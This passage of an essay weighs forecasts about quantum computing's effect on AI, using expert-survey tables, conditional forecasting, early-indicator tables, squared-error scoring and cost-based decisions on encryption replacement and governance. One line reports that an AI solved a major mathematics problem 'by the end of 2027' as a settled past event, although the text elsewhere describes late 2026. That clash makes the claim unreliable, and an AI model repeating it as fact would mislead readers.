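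Rashid and Khan therefore differ mainly on access. Rashid expects it to stay concentrated, while Khan's hopes depend on it becoming general. Both assume that quantum computers will make AI much more powerful, and this assumption is the weakest part of both forecasts. Duke and Meils (2024) make the same assumption in *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age?* when they call the analysis of huge collections of personal data "ideal for quantum systems". But surveillance footage, for example, is classical data, so slow loading and hardware overhead would probably cancel any quantum speedup in analysing it.

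Khan's medical forecast has better support because it depends partly on simulating molecules. It also depends less on access to quantum computers than he suggests, since a drug discovered on one company's machine could help patients everywhere if they could afford it. Khan also predicted that quantum computing would strengthen AI in fields including natural language processing, but classical language models have since made enormous progress there without it.

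Ten Holter, Inglesant and colleagues, in *Towards responsible quantum computing*, asked 38 experts in 2023 to rate eight possible futures. Five of them bear on this disagreement:

| Scenario | Experts who expected a high impact | Experts who gave it a high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only some countries or regions have access | 18 | 21 |
| One company or a small group dominates the market | 21 | 10 |
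| Codebreaking outpaces the defences | 27 | 10 |
| Quantum computers save energy and help find ways to limit climate change | 26 | 9 |
| Open collaboration spreads the benefits fairly | 21 | 8 |

Unequal access was the only one of the eight scenarios that more than half of the experts considered highly probable. It is also among the easiest to foresee, because national investment is already very uneven. But Ten Holter and colleagues deliberately left "high", "medium" and "low" loosely defined, so nobody will be able to calculate how accurate the experts were. The climate scenario also combines two claims, one about the machines' energy use and one about the discoveries they would enable.

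### Deciding without a reliable forecast

A forecaster can make a long chain of events more manageable by estimating the probability of each event given that the earlier ones happen. For example, an analyst might estimate the chance that drug companies will routinely use quantum computing within five years of the first machine with 1,000 good logical qubits, rather than predict that quantum computing will transform medicine. If the machine arrives late, the analyst changes the date but can keep the rest of the estimate.

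Conditional forecasts also show which news matters. In the earlier example with five correlated links, a working machine would raise the estimated probability of the next link from 50% to 68%, because it would be evidence that the whole field is doing well. Independent links would stay at 50%. Useful early indicators include:

| Link | What to watch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working machine | About 100 logical qubits with error rates near 10^−10 | One stored logical qubit at 5 × 10^−6 |
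| Useful algorithm for AI | A method that beats classical processors after counting data loading and readout | None known |
| No classical rival | A practical advantage that survives sustained attempts to match it | None conclusive |
| Affordable access | The price of an hour on a quantum computer compared with a classical one | $1,000 to $5,000 against $0.05 in 2024, according to Bobier and colleagues |
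| Adoption | Regular payments from customers whose business relies on the results | Government research money is the most common source of funds in the QED-C survey |
| Institutions | The share of important systems with post-quantum encryption | Many organisations far from finished |

Forecasters should also state probabilities and dates that others can score. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. It did, so his score is 0.93², or about 0.86. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

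Some decisions do not require a precise forecast. If replacing its encryption costs a company $1 million and prevents a possible loss of $10 million, the replacement is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 10%. The experts surveyed by Mosca and Piani put the average chance of a codebreaking machine within ten years at 28% to 49%. Even if only half of the unprotected companies then suffered the loss, a company's chance of loss would be 14% to 25%, so replacing the encryption would be worthwhile anywhere in the experts' range.

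The same calculation does not settle whether a company should fund a $10 million project to build quantum AI that would earn $100 million if all five links held. The break-even probability is again 10%, but estimates of the probability that all five hold range from 0.03% to 33%. The company could run a small trial on rented machines for far less money and stop if the early indicators did not improve.

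Governments can also choose rules that are useful whether or not quantum computers succeed. In the survey by Ten Holter and colleagues, 63% of the experts wanted governance mechanisms as early as possible, but one objected that governance blocks creativity. Rules about particular uses partly avoid this conflict because they do not restrict research on quantum computers. Duke and Meils suggest limits on social scoring and on combining personal data from many sources, which would protect people from classical AI today and from any quantum version later.

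Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Manufacturers follow this advice when they build devices with replaceable encryption algorithms, because they do not need to know which algorithm will fail, or whether a quantum computer or an AI system will break it first.
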